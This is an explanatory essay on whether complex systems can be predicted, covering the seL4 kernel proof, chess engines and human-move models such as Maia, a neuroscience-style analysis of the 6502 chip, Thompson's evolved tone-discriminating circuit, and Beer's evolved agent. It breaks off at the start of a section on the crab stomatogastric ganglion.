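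The seL4 proof gives a guarantee about the kernel but doesn't predict what it will do next, because that depends on the requests it receives from other programs. The guarantee also rests on assumptions about everything outside the C code. In 2009 it assumed the correctness of the processor, about 600 lines of hand-written assembly code, and the compiler, which translates C into machine instructions. Later work removed the need to assume the compiler was correct by proving that the translated instructions match the C code. The proof still relies on the processor, and in 2018 researchers showed with an attack called Spectre that common processors can leak secrets through the timing of their operations. The original specification did not describe timing, so the proof gave no protection against this.

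## Chess engines and human chess players

The seL4 team kept their kernel simple enough to prove things about, but programmers who write a chess engine want it to find better moves than they could find themselves. IBM's engineers achieved this with Deep Blue, which lost a match to the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 4 games to 2 in February 1996 and beat him by 3.5 to 2.5 in 1997. Anyone can now download a stronger engine, and some, such as Stockfish, come with their full source code, whereas nobody can write down the algorithm by which Kasparov chose his moves. Yet a spectator who plays badly usually can't guess the next move of either Stockfish or Kasparov, and she can be almost sure that either would beat her.

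### How an engine chooses a move

A traditional engine has two main parts, a search and an evaluation function. The search lists every legal move in the current position, every legal reply to each, and so on down to some depth. Programmers measure depth in ply, and one ply is a single move by one player. The evaluation function scores the position at the end of each line of moves by adding up the values of the pieces and adjusting the total for features such as an exposed king. The score is in units of one pawn, and a positive score favours White.

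The engine then works backwards. Suppose White can play A or B, and Black has two replies to A, which lead to positions worth +0.5 and +0.3. Black will choose the reply that is worse for White, so A is worth +0.3. The engine turns to B and finds that the first reply it tries wins a knight for Black, for a score of −2.8. B can't be worth more than that, whatever Black's other replies lead to, so the engine skips them and plays A. Programmers call this alpha-beta pruning, and it doesn't change the value of the best move. With 30 legal moves in each position, a search to 12 ply has about 5 × 10¹⁷ lines to follow, and perfect pruning would cut that to about 1.5 billion.

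John Horgan, in *The Deep Blue Team Plots Its Next Move*, interviewed Deep Blue's builders three weeks after the 1996 match. They said it searched all possible moves up to 12 ply and followed some lines further. One of them, Murray Campbell, said it searched around 20 billion positions to choose a move.

Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on DeepMind's AlphaZero, uses a neural network that takes in a position and gives a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. The engine uses these numbers to search mostly the promising moves, then plays the move it has explored most. Stockfish's evaluation function used to be a set of rules written by human experts, but it is now a neural network too.

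### Foreseeing the winner without the moves

In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, asked what a weak chess player like himself could mean by calling Kasparov better than a lesser grandmaster, "Mr. G". He could only guess either man's next move by looking for the best move he could see, so he would make the same guess for both. Believing that Kasparov was better didn't change these guesses, but it let him predict who would win. He compared this to being driven to the airport by a friend in an unfamiliar city. The passenger can predict that they will arrive even though she can't predict any of the turns. To do so, she needs to know that her friend wants her to catch the flight, plans well and knows the roads. This is a prediction from Dennett's intentional stance. In a companion essay, *Expected Creative Surprises*, Yudkowsky described this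 combination of unpredictable actions and predictable outcomes as a "weird balance".

The online reference work Arbital explains, in its entry *Vinge's Principle*, why a weak player can't predict a chess engine's moves. The principle is named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who had trouble writing about characters more intelligent than himself. If you could always predict Deep Blue's next move, you could play as well as it does by making the moves you expected from it. Anyone who plays worse than Deep Blue therefore can't predict all its moves. This includes its programmers, who gave up the ability to foresee its moves when they built something that played better than they did.

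Playing as well as an engine isn't enough to predict its moves, either. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) ran several engines on positions from human games. The strongest versions of Stockfish and Leela they tested chose the same move only 47 per cent of the time. Many positions have more than one good move, so two strong players can choose different ones.

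Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* describes an imaginary opponent, RandomBlue. In each position, you write down a probability for every move that Deep Blue might make, and RandomBlue picks its move at random using those probabilities. Your forecasts of the next move are identical for the two opponents, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and have a much better chance against RandomBlue. A move you thought unlikely is probably bad if RandomBlue makes it, but Deep Blue plays the move that came out best in its search, so an unlikely move from Deep Blue is probably better than you realised.

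Your list might be calibrated. If there are 20 legal moves and you give each a probability of 5 per cent, exactly one in twenty is played, which matches your probabilities, although your logarithmic score is a poor −4.3. Deep Blue and RandomBlue play differently because of computation you haven't done. With unlimited computing power, you would give probability 1 to the move Deep Blue makes, so RandomBlue would play the same move.

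One reader of *Belief in Intelligence* objected that a pinball also takes an unpredictable path to a predictable end, the hole at the bottom of the machine. Somebody replied that the chances of each bounce are enough to work out where the ball ends up. The chances you would give to each of Kasparov's moves don't tell you who will win unless you also know that he is trying to win. Another comment used a thermostat set to 20°C. Predicting when it will switch the heating on requires knowing the weather and how many people are in the room, but the room's temperature is easy to predict. This is a good objection to the idea that only intelligent systems, or systems we don't understand, reach predictable results through unpredictable actions, since we know exactly how a thermostat works. Each of its actions depends on how far the room is from the set temperature, so the temperature stays steady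 while the actions vary.

Chess players make numerical forecasts of results with Elo ratings, named after the physicist Arpad Elo. A win counts as 1 point, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. If one player's rating is d points above the other's, her expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

For a gap of 400 points, 10^(−1) is 0.1, so E = 1/1.1, or about 0.91. In a hundred games she should score about 91 points, perhaps from 91 wins and 9 losses or from 82 wins and 18 draws. The formula uses no information about how either player thinks or what moves they make.

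The formula can also convert a score into a rating gap. For *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) played 2,000 games between Leela with a new network and Leela with an older one. The new version won 846, drew 931 and lost 223, an average score of 0.656. Solving the formula for d gives 400 × log₁₀(0.656/0.344), a gap of about 112 points.

Forecasts of this kind depend on the players' records, which can go out of date. According to *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, most experts expected Kasparov to score at least four points out of six in the 1997 match, largely because he had dominated the end of their first match. IBM had improved the machine since then, and Kasparov scored two and a half.

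### Running the code by hand

A reader of Arbital's entry objected that anybody could carry out Deep Blue's computations on paper and so predict its exact moves. A person working through one position per second, without sleep, would need about 630 years to get through 20 billion positions for a single move. The entry allows for this by saying that the programmers can't predict the moves "without machine aid".

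But the objection doesn't refute the argument, even if we ignore the time the search takes. Someone who works through the whole search finds a move as good as Deep Blue's and can play it, so she can play chess very well, though very slowly. The same is true of someone who runs the program on a second computer. The principle rules out only a person who can get all of Deep Blue's moves, by any method, but can't play as well as Deep Blue in the time that method takes. The principle is therefore close to a truism, and it matters in practice because chess games are timed.

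Running an algorithm without a shortcut still counts as prediction if the answer arrives before the event, as it would if a faster computer ran Deep Blue's program. But each run gives the answer for only one position, and the person who runs it may have no idea why the move is good. Even Deep Blue's builders had trouble explaining its moves. When a colleague suggested during Horgan's interview that they explain some, Campbell said it was hard because of the size of the search. The machine printed only the main line of moves.

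The builders' understanding of the mechanism was more useful for general predictions. Campbell could predict that Deep Blue would never accept a draw, because its rules didn't allow it to, although its operators could accept one on its behalf. He also said that nobody could bluff it. Near the end of the first game, Kasparov was trying to checkmate Deep Blue, but it didn't respond to the threat because its search had shown that it was one step ahead. The team's manager said that a human player would have been scared. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out that even a novice, who can't imagine everything a chess program might do on the board, can predict that it won't knock the board over.

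### Endgame tables and parallel search

Arbital makes an exception to Vinge's principle for domains so simple that people already know the best play. Chess becomes one of these when few pieces are left. Programmers have built tables that give the result of every such position under perfect play, and they did it by working backwards from the end:

1. List every possible position with the chosen pieces, and mark those in which the player to move is already checkmated as lost.
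2. Mark a position as won if the player to move can reach a position that is lost for the opponent.
3. Mark a position as lost if every legal move leads to a position that is won for the opponent.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until they add nothing new. The remaining positions are draws.

By 2018 these tables covered all positions with up to seven pieces, including the kings. If an engine uses them, an observer with the same tables can look up how the game will end with perfect play. She can also name the engine's move whenever only one move keeps the win. If several do, she has to know how the engine chooses among them. Looking up the answer takes almost no work because somebody has already computed and stored it. No one could store a table for the whole game, which has roughly 10⁴⁴ possible positions.

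An engine that uses multi-threaded search, in which several processors explore the moves at once, can choose different moves in the same position. Horgan asked whether Deep Blue always made the same move in a given position. Feng-hsiung Hsu, who had designed its predecessor, said that it might behave differently even with the same position, program and hardware. In many parallel engines, the processors share a store of results for positions they have already examined. Tiny differences in timing determine which processor stores its result first, and this affects which lines the others skip. If two moves have nearly equal scores, this can change which one ranks higher. Campbell described this as minor changes in the initial conditions producing large changes in the outcome.

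The timing acts as an extra input that nobody records, so the same position can lead to more than one run of the program. Someone could follow the code correctly and still predict the wrong move. Running Stockfish on a single thread, with a fixed limit on the number of positions it searches, removes the problem. The problem hardly matters to a spectator who only wants to know who will win, since the engine rates the competing moves as almost equally good.

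### Predicting human players from their games

No one can run a human player's algorithm, but billions of human games have been recorded online. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg used games from the website Lichess to train Maia, a family of nine neural networks similar to Leela's. Leela learns to win by playing against itself, whereas each Maia network learned from 12 million games to predict the next move of human players in one narrow rating band. The bands range from 1100 to 1900. Each network receives the current position and the last twelve ply, and predicts the move to which it gives the highest probability, without searching ahead.

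McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg tested the networks on about 500,000 positions per rating band. They left out the first ten ply of each game, which many players know by heart, and moves by players with less than 30 seconds on the clock. They then did the same with ordinary engines. For each program, the table gives the rating band it predicted best and its accuracy there:

| Program | Rating of the players | Moves predicted |
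|---|---|---|
| Maia, trained on players rated 1100 | 1200 | 50.8% |
| Maia, trained on players rated 1500 | 1700 | 52.2% |
| Maia, trained on players rated 1900 | 1900 | 52.9% |
| Leela, strongest version | 1900 | 46.0% |
| Stockfish, 1 ply | 1900 | 39.1% |
| Stockfish, 5 ply | 1900 | 35.4% |
| Stockfish, 15 ply | 1900 | 41.1% |

Chess websites commonly weaken an engine for human opponents by making it search less deeply. This makes it easier to beat but doesn't make it play like a weak human. Every version of Stockfish predicted strong players' moves better than weak players' moves, and the version that searched deepest was the most accurate for players of almost every rating. Maia's accuracy, by contrast, peaked near the rating of the players whose games it was trained on. Adding a small search to Maia reduced its accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points, although search is essential to strong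 play. Maia was also better than Leela at predicting serious mistakes.

A program can predict players' moves well and still mispredict their results. The book *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) reports that the Maia network trained on players rated around 1100 had reached a rating of 1487 in fast games on Lichess. If the two ratings are comparable, it would score about 0.90 points per game against the players it imitates. This is probably because weak players make many different mistakes, so the most common move in a position is often sound. A network that always plays the most common move avoids most of the errors that lose games for individual players.

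Several groups have improved on Maia. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) replaced the nine networks with one that takes the players' ratings as an input. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) introduced Allie, which treats a game as a sequence of moves, much as a language model treats a text. Allie also predicts how long a player will think and when she will resign. *Chessformer* introduced Maia-3, which treats each square of the board as a separate unit. On a shared test of 884,049 positions, Monroe and colleagues report accuracies of 51.6 per cent for the original Maia, 52.0 for Maia-2, 55.9 for Allie and 57.1 for Maia-3. *Matilda* (2026), a paper on imitating strong players, calls Maia-3 the most accurate current predictor of human moves.

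Accuracy measures only how often the top guess was right. The networks also give probabilities, and the smallest version of Maia-3 has a logarithmic score of about −2.0 per move, the same as always giving the move actually played a probability of one in four. Giving equal probability to 30 legal moves would score −4.9.

Six years of work have raised accuracy by less than six percentage points. Monroe and colleagues suggest that accuracy for weak and middling players is close to a ceiling of about 50 per cent, because their moves are simple but inconsistent. This is a conjecture based on accuracy levelling off as networks get larger. A ceiling could mean that a weak player would often choose differently if she met the same position again, or that her choice depends on something the network doesn't receive. Strong players are more consistent but harder to model, and the improvement was largest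 for them, at up to 5 points over earlier networks without search.

Some of the missing information concerns the particular player. Giving a small Maia-3 network the seven previous positions raised its accuracy from 54.0 to 55.4 per cent, even though a player rarely needs them to find a good move. Monroe and colleagues think these positions reveal something about the player. According to *Matilda*, training Maia further on one person's games raises its accuracy by 4 to 5 percentage points, but this takes at least 5,000 games and doesn't work with 1,000. A later method, Maia4All, needs far fewer games because it starts from the most similar players it has already modelled.

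The same approach works about as well on an engine. Monroe and colleagues trained small networks to predict, without searching, the moves that Leela's search would favour. The best network matched Leela in 58.5 per cent of test positions, close to Maia-3's 57.1 per cent for people, although the positions and network sizes differed. The researchers note that no network could reach 100 per cent, partly because Leela's play in these games was nondeterministic. An observer who wants better predictions can run Leela itself, whereas for a person she can only collect more games or build a better model.

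Maia is a behavioural model, meaning one that researchers fit to a system's past behaviour without claiming anything about its mechanism. Psychologists also build such models of other human choices. Maia contains no theory of how people think about chess. Observers may be tempted to infer how a player thinks from its moves, as Kasparov did with Deep Blue. Nautilus' *Why the Chess Computer Deep Blue Played Like a Human* (2014) quotes him as writing after the 1997 match that the machine had shown "a very human sense of danger".

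Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Dumb*, studied how Maia-2 reproduces weak players' mistakes. They collected more than a million positions in which the network predicts a serious mistake at its lowest rating setting and the best move at its highest. The network uses the same weights at every setting. They trained simple classifiers to detect 172 facts about the board, such as a threat to a particular piece, from the network's internal activity. The classifiers were correct about 96 per cent of the time, and the rating setting made almost no difference to their accuracy.

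They then retrained only the network's last layer, which turns its internal activity into a move. At the lowest settings, the share of these positions in which the network chose the best move rose from 14.4 to 82.8 per cent. The new layer may have learned some chess during retraining, but the classifiers had already found the threats without it. When Maia-2 predicts that a beginner will leave her knight to be captured, its internal activity usually still represents the attack on the knight, even though the beginner may not have noticed it.

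## A designed chip and an evolved circuit

Researchers who look inside a system, as Jiao and colleagues did with Maia-2, often have no independent account of how it works, so they can't check whether they have found its real mechanism. Engineers do have such an account of a microprocessor, because they plan it in full before anyone builds it. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to a well-known chip and compared the results with what engineers know about it. According to Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*, Jonas and Kording had come to doubt that their field's big-data experiments were achieving anything.

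About twenty years earlier, Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex had produced a circuit that nobody designed. A computer arranged its parts by trial and error, and Thompson then had to find out how it worked.

### A simulation of every transistor

Jonas and Kording chose the MOS 6502, which a small team designed in the 1970s. It ran the Apple I, and a nearly identical version ran an early Atari games console. A group called Visual6502 had already mapped its wiring. They dissolved the casing in hot sulphuric acid, photographed the silicon through a microscope, and traced the wires partly with software and partly by hand. Their map contains 3,510 transistors that act as switches, and they inferred another 1,018 supporting transistors from the layout. They also wrote a simulator that computes the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire at each step.

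Jonas and Kording used a faster version of the simulator to run three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, for ten seconds of console time each. They treated the games as three behaviours of one animal. Nobody played them, because the simulator had no controls and was too slow, so the recordings cover only each game's startup. The simulator ran 1,000 clock cycles per second, compared with about 1.2 million for the chip in an Atari, so each ten-second recording took more than three hours.

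Anyone with this simulator can predict every dot on the screen by running it. They need the wiring, the rule for how a transistor responds to its inputs, the game's code and the starting state, but they don't need to know what any group of transistors is for.

An engineering student could explain how a microprocessor works. The chip repeatedly fetches an instruction from memory, and a decoder turns the instruction into signals that switch other parts on or off. Registers hold the numbers the chip is working on, and the arithmetic unit adds and subtracts them. The arithmetic unit contains adders, which are made of logic gates, and each gate is made of a few transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether the methods of neuroscience would lead to a description like this.

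### Neuroscience methods on the chip

The wiring diagram gave perhaps the most encouraging result. In *Automatic discovery of cell types and microcircuitry from neural connectomics* (2014), Jonas and Kording had described a program for sorting the parts of a wiring diagram into types by their positions and connections. In a region of the 6502 with three registers, the program picked out transistors that store bits, others that mostly invert a signal, and others that control the traffic between the registers and a shared set of wires. Chip designers would recognise these groups. But the program did not show how the chip carries out an instruction, and the transistors it sorted are all physically of one kind.

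Jonas and Kording then disabled the transistors one at a time, much as neuroscientists study the effects of damage to parts of the brain. They forced each transistor to stay on and checked whether each of the three games still drew its first picture. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games. For another 200 transistors, it stopped two games, and for 186 it stopped only one. Disabling any one of the rest, a little under half of the total, made no difference.

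The 186 transistors belong to simple components, such as adders, that any program might use, so they are not specifically Donkey Kong transistors. The games differ in which of them they need while starting up. The results can be used to predict exactly what the same damage will do to the same game, but Jonas and Kording thought they were unlikely to carry over to other games. They compared this with a joke by the biologist Yuri Lazebnik, who imagined colleagues studying radios by shooting metal particles at them and noting which damaged parts went with which faults.

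Neuroscientists also measure tuning curves, which plot how often a neuron fires against some feature of what an animal sees. Jonas and Kording counted each time a transistor switched from off to on as a firing, and plotted the rate against the brightness of the latest dot on the screen. A few transistors responded strongly to particular brightness levels. They gave five examples, and knew from the chip's design that none was directly involved in setting the brightness. The transistors were probably more active at some stages of the game than at others, and the picture on the screen also changed between stages.

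*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* measured how often 64 of a chip's transistors switched together. Most pairs were almost uncorrelated, which suggests that each transistor can be treated as independent. But a model that assumed independence failed badly at predicting how often many transistors would switch at once. Other researchers had found the same combination of weak correlations between pairs and strong correlations across the group in real neurons, and had hoped it would help them learn how neurons interact, but the chip produced it with much simpler interactions.

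They also averaged the switching within regions of the chip, to imitate electrodes that pick up the combined activity of many neurons. The averages contained rhythms that differed from region to region and had a mix of frequencies much like the brain's. Some neuroscientists treat such rhythms as clues to how brain regions communicate, but in the chip they are by-products of the computation.

Jonas and Kording then used these averages to test for causes using Granger causality. To test whether X influences Y, a researcher forecasts Y first from its own past, then from the past of both X and Y. If the second forecast is better, X is said to "Granger-cause" Y. The test correctly found that the decoder affects the chip's status bits and that the registers affect the accumulator, a special register that holds results. But in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's effect on the other registers, and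 in Donkey Kong it reported a link between two parts of the decoder that work independently. Such errors are unsurprising because the test measures whether one signal helps to forecast another, and signals from two parts that follow the same program can do so even if neither part affects the other.

Finally, Jonas and Kording analysed the activity of all 3,510 transistors at once. They used a method called non-negative matrix factorisation to describe each transistor's activity as a mixture of six underlying signals, then compared those six with 25 known signals in the chip. Two matched the two phases of the clock that keeps the chip in step, and another matched the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. Someone without the chip's plan would have had six unlabelled curves. They also chose to use six signals because that number gave the results that were easiest to interpret.

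### Modules as a shortcut

None of these methods found the cycle of fetching, decoding and carrying out instructions. Engineers value knowing this cycle because it lets them predict the chip's behaviour without simulating it.

An adder for eight-bit numbers, for example, has 17 inputs, each 0 or 1: eight for each number and one for a carry from an earlier sum. That makes 2¹⁷, or 131,072, combinations. Engineers can build it as a chain of eight one-bit adders, each of which adds two bits and the carry from its neighbour. A one-bit adder has only three inputs, so a table of eight lines describes it completely. Anyone who has this table and knows how the chain is connected can work out all 131,072 answers. The same table is enough for a 32-bit adder built the same way, which has about 3.7 × 10¹⁹ combinations.

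A part like the one-bit adder is called a module. The shortcut works only if a module does the same thing wherever it is placed and the rest of the circuit affects it only through its listed inputs. Designers work to ensure this. For example, signals take different times to travel along different routes, so a gate may briefly produce a wrong output before the last signal arrives. In most digital chips, a clock ticks slowly enough for every signal to settle before the next step begins, so someone predicting the result can ignore the exact delays.

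Modules can be combined into larger modules. A programmer who reads in the 6502's manual that an instruction adds a number to the accumulator can predict the result without thinking about adders or transistors. *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021) defines reverse engineering as requiring a description that is short as well as faithful, which rules out storing a simulation of the whole system.

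### Is a chip a fair test?

Many readers objected that a brain is not a microprocessor, and Jonas and Kording agreed. Neurons have far more inputs than transistors, work in parallel and much more slowly, and are products of evolution. But Jonas and Kording argued that several of the differences should make the chip easier to understand. It has only one type of transistor, it contains no randomness, and a researcher can record or change anything in the simulation. They saw little reason to expect the same methods to give more meaningful results on brains.

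*Could a neuroscientist understand a computer?* (2017), a post on a critic's blog, questions the big brain projects' assumption that the brain works like a supercomputer. If it doesn't, a method could fail on the chip and still be right for the brain. For example, averaging a region's activity makes more sense if the region contains many noisy neurons that do similar jobs than if it contains a few transistors that all do different ones. Jonas and Kording conceded that tuning curves may be easier to justify for brains, because brain areas seem more specialised, though they suspected this might be an illusion.

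I would be wrong, then, to read the study as proof that these methods fail on brains.

It does show that rhythms, tuning curves and weak correlations can all appear in a system while revealing little about how it works, so finding them in a brain is not enough to establish what they are for. Stanford's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* adds that nobody knows whether the brain has modules that would allow a summary like the engineer's.

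The experiment was also limited because Jonas and Kording could not choose which instructions the chip carried out. If it had repeated a single addition, disabling transistors one at a time would have shown which ones addition needs. They suggested comparing several processors, developing methods that look for modules within modules, and starting from better theories, since a researcher who knows that chips contain adders can search for one. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) also stresses the need for theory, arguing that the study had all the data it needed but lacked a prior idea of which structures do which jobs.

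### A circuit evolved to tell two tones apart

Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, used a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose circuit a computer can change by writing to the chip's memory. The chip had a 64 by 64 grid of cells, and he used a 10 by 10 corner of it. Each cell can perform a simple logical operation on signals from its four neighbours and pass signals on to them. Eighteen bits set what a cell does and where its signals go, so 1,800 bits describe the whole circuit.

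The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. This would be easy with a clock to time the waves, but Thompson provided no clock and no components outside the chip. Many people thought the task impossible. A signal crosses a cell in a few billionths of a second, while one wave of the lower tone lasts a thousandth of a second.

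He used a genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on natural selection:

1. Generate 50 random strings of 1,800 bits.
2. Load each string onto the real chip and play it five half-second bursts of each tone, in random order.
3. Measure the average output voltage during each burst, and score the circuit by how much the averages for the two tones differ.
4. Copy the best string unchanged into the next generation. Produce the other 49 from parents chosen so that higher-scoring strings tend to have more offspring. Most offspring combine two parents, and each has an average of 2.7 random changes.
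5. Repeat from step 2 for 5,000 generations.

Each test took five seconds. The whole run took two to three weeks and tested at most 250,000 of the 2¹⁸⁰⁰ possible settings. The scoring had to reward very small improvements. Thompson's earlier attempts, which recorded only whether the output was above or below a threshold, had failed.

The best of the first 50 circuits produced a constant 5 volts regardless of the input tone. By generation 220, the best circuit was more or less copying its input. By generation 2,800, it separated the tones except for some rapid flickering, and the last stray spikes disappeared at around generation 4,100. Before then, the circuits produced waveforms that Thompson said would look absurd to a digital designer. The cells are built from transistors that can take intermediate voltages. They behave like logic gates only if the designer follows certain rules, and the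 scoring did not favour circuits that followed those rules.

### Cells that matter without a connection

Thompson first traced every path by which a signal could reach the output. Only about half of the 100 cells were on such a path. He then wrote a program that fixed cells at a constant value, one after another, and kept each change if the circuit still worked. The circuit still worked with all but 32 of the cells fixed.

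Some of the 32 cells had no connected path to the output. According to the circuit diagram, holding them constant should have been safe, but the circuit got worse when Thompson did it. For most of these cells the effect was small, such as an occasional unwanted pulse or a short delay. Holding one cell constant badly damaged performance, even though the result of its operation went nowhere. Thompson suggested that these cells might affect their neighbours through the shared power supply or electromagnetic fields.

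The circuit's behaviour also depended on temperature. The chip had stayed within about five degrees of 31°C while the circuit was evolving, and the finished circuit worked perfectly over that range. When Thompson warmed the chip to 43°C with a light bulb, the output began to drop out during the higher tone. On a cool evening he opened the laboratory windows, which brought the chip down to 23.5°C, and the output began to pulse during the lower tone. The circuit had no clock, so its timing depended on the electrical properties of its parts, which change with temperature.

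When Thompson moved the best circuit to another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7 per cent. Another member of the final population came within 0.1 per cent of a perfect score there, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. The original circuit also performed worse on a second chip of the same model.

Thompson knew all 1,800 bits, but they were not enough to determine what the circuit would do, because the same bits gave different results in different places and at different temperatures. Copying his configuration leaves out part of the mechanism, whereas a copy of Deep Blue's program chooses moves of the same quality on any working computer of the same speed. Predicting the circuit from its parts would also require knowing the tiny delays and stray electrical effects in that piece of silicon, which nobody had listed. Measuring the circuit's responses would still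 make much of its behaviour predictable. At 31°C, it gave a steady 5 volts for every frequency Thompson tried above 4.5 kHz and a steady 0 volts for every one he tried below 1.6 kHz, although the evolutionary run had used only two frequencies.

### What a later analysis explained

Thompson and his colleague Paul Layzell later investigated how the circuit worked. They drew it as an ordinary logic diagram and found three parts, which they called A, B and C. Parts A and B contain loops, in which a signal can travel round and affect itself. Whenever the input is high, the logic breaks these loops, and within 20 billionths of a second everything in A and B stops changing. Part C, which supplies the output, also stays still.

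The input stays high for 500 microseconds in each cycle of the lower tone and for 50 microseconds in each cycle of the higher one. Within 0.2 microseconds after the input drops, the output moves to the correct level. The circuit therefore responds to the length of the pulse, even though none of its logic appears to be active during the pulse.

Thompson and Layzell looked for hidden activity by measuring the power consumption, bringing internal signals out to the chip's pins, and building a detector for very brief pulses, but they found none. A computer simulation of the circuit could not tell the tones apart, and neither could a version they built from separate chips. They also went back through the evolutionary record to the first ancestor that responded to frequency. After each pulse, it oscillated at one of two rates, depending on how long the pulse had been. It had the same logic diagram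 as its parent, which could not distinguish the tones.

Their best guess was that an electric charge slowly builds up or drains away somewhere in the chip during the pulse, but they could not confirm it. They did understand the later steps. The unknown effect changes how part A starts to oscillate when the pulse ends, and parts B and C turn this difference into a steady output. The delays on the wires from A are critical, and the unconnected cells matter because they lie on or beside these wires.

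This incomplete explanation still supported a useful prediction. An engineer would worry that a circuit tested for five seconds at a time might go wrong after a week. Thompson and Layzell argued that this was very unlikely, because the logic returns to the same fixed state whenever the input is high, so errors cannot build up. Their argument is weaker than a proof, because whatever stores the pulse's length survives this reset.

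Other evolved circuits have been hard to explain too. Layzell and Jon Bird evolved oscillators, and Salon's *When machines breed* (2004) reports that even the ones that worked as intended often could not be understood when they were analysed later.

### Why designers restrict their parts

Thompson wrote that a person designing such a circuit on paper would have to consider equations for the electrical interactions of every piece of metal and silicon in it. Designers avoid this by dividing a system into parts they can understand separately, restricting how the parts interact, and doing the same at each higher level. The 6502's adders and registers came from this process. The restrictions make a chip easier to design and its behaviour easier for others to predict.

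A genetic algorithm keeps a change that raises the score, whether the change improves one cell's operation or makes it disturb its neighbour in a helpful way. No cell has a separate function, so a table of what each cell does by itself can leave out the interactions that produce the result. Thompson thought that allowing these interactions let his circuit use much less silicon than a human design would, though he admitted that a brilliant designer might prove him wrong.

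An evolved circuit can have modules. Thompson and Layzell could describe the three parts of their circuit separately to some extent, and part C mostly holds the output steady. But an engineer can rely on the modules described in a designed chip's manual, while an observer of an evolved circuit has to find out whether it has any.

### An evolved agent that yielded to analysis

Randall Beer showed that at least one evolved system can be analysed in great detail, although Discover quotes Inman Harvey, who worked with Thompson at Sussex, as saying of evolved robots that "you can't analyze how they work". Beer's *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent* (2003) studies a simulated agent that moves left and right while objects fall towards it. The agent has to catch circles and avoid diamonds. It senses them with seven rays, each of which gives a stronger signal the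 nearer the object it touches.

The agent has 14 artificial neurons: seven for the rays, five in the middle and two that drive its motion. Each neuron has a state s that changes according to the equation

τ ds/dt = −s + (weighted signals from other neurons) + (input from the eye).

The constant τ sets how quickly the neuron responds. A genetic algorithm chose the weights and the other constants, scoring the agent only on how close it ended up to each object. Unlike Thompson's circuit, the agent exists only in a simulation, so these equations describe it completely.

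After 80 generations, the best agent scored 99.83 per cent on the 24 starting positions used in its evolution and 97.08 per cent on 10,000 random ones. It first moves to centre the object in its view, then scans back and forth across it. One of its failures follows from symmetry alone. If a diamond starts exactly overhead, the object, the body and the nervous system are all left-right symmetric, so nothing can push the agent to one side and it has to catch the diamond instead of avoiding it.

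Beer then tested the agent on new shapes, partway between a circle and a diamond. The agent caught the rounder ones and avoided the more pointed ones, with one exception, though it also caught quite a few that were nearly diamonds. By adding and removing corners, Beer found that the side corners decided the response and the corner facing the agent hardly mattered. This suggested that the agent was responding mainly to width.

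To test the idea, Beer tried lines, wedges, ellipses and other diamonds of various widths. The circle is 30 units wide and the original diamond about 42. For every kind of shape, the agent switched from catching to avoiding at a width of about 33, and the odd band of catches appeared again at about 40. An observer who knows this rule can therefore predict the response to a new shape by measuring only its width. Beer found the rule through experiments on the agent's behaviour, but he needed the equations to explain the odd band of catches.

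The whole system has 16 changing quantities: the states of the 14 neurons and the object's horizontal and vertical position relative to the agent. Because 16 dimensions can't be pictured, Beer plotted different combinations of three. The clearest plot used the object's two coordinates and the output of one middle neuron. The paths of objects that start on the left form one bundle and those that start on the right form another, and the two bundles wind around each other as the agent scans. With a circle, the bundles meet at the centre at the end of the fall, so the agent catches it. As the shape gets wider, the bundles unwind and end up far apart, so the agent avoids it. For shapes that are nearly diamonds, the bundles happen to meet again at an earlier crossing, the third, and the agent catches some of those too.

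To find out when the agent decides, Beer also replaced circles with diamonds, or diamonds with circles, in mid-fall. Until very late in the fall, the agent's final response depended on exactly when he made the swap. He concluded that it makes no sense to say the agent has decided before it has nearly finished acting. There may therefore be no early "circle" signal to find in any one of its neurons.

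This account took 35 journal pages for a single agent with 14 neurons, even though Beer had perfect records and could run unlimited experiments. He chose the best agent from 14 evolutionary runs, of which only seven produced an agent that scored above 90 per cent. He presented the work as preparation for analysing many such agents to find general principles.

Later studies applied similar methods to other tasks. In *The Dynamics of Associative Learning*, Phattanasri and colleagues evolved circuits that learn an association even though their connection strengths never change. Someone who assumed that learning requires changes in connections would have wrongly predicted that these circuits couldn't learn. In *The Dynamics of Social Interaction Among Evolved Model Agents* (2023), Merritt, Severino and Izquierdo studied pairs of agents that have to keep up an interaction with each other. They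 found 26 circuits that performed reliably when both partners had the same one, then paired agents with different circuits. Some of these pairs did well and others badly, and the similarity of the two circuits' evolved parameters did not predict which.

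## Two small nervous systems with known wiring

Beer could write down every equation that governed his evolved agent. Nobody can do that for an animal, but biologists have detailed wiring maps of two small nervous systems. One is a cluster of about thirty neurons that moves a crab's stomach, and the other is the whole nervous system of *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a roundworm about a millimetre long. A wiring map, or connectome, shows which neurons connect to which and by how many synapses, but not how strong each synapse is or what electrical properties each neuron has.

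### The rhythm of a crab's stomach

Crabs and lobsters grind their food inside the stomach, and muscles around its outlet, the pylorus, then squeeze and filter it. These muscles follow the pyloric rhythm, which repeats every second or two. The neurons that produce it sit in the stomatogastric ganglion. Researchers can remove this ganglion and keep it in a dish, where the rhythm continues without the rest of the animal. One cycle works like this:

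1. A pacemaker neuron called AB fires a burst of electrical pulses, which it can do without any input. Two neurons called PD burst with it because they have direct electrical connections to it.
2. AB and PD inhibit a neuron called LP and a group of five to eight neurons called PY, which fall silent.
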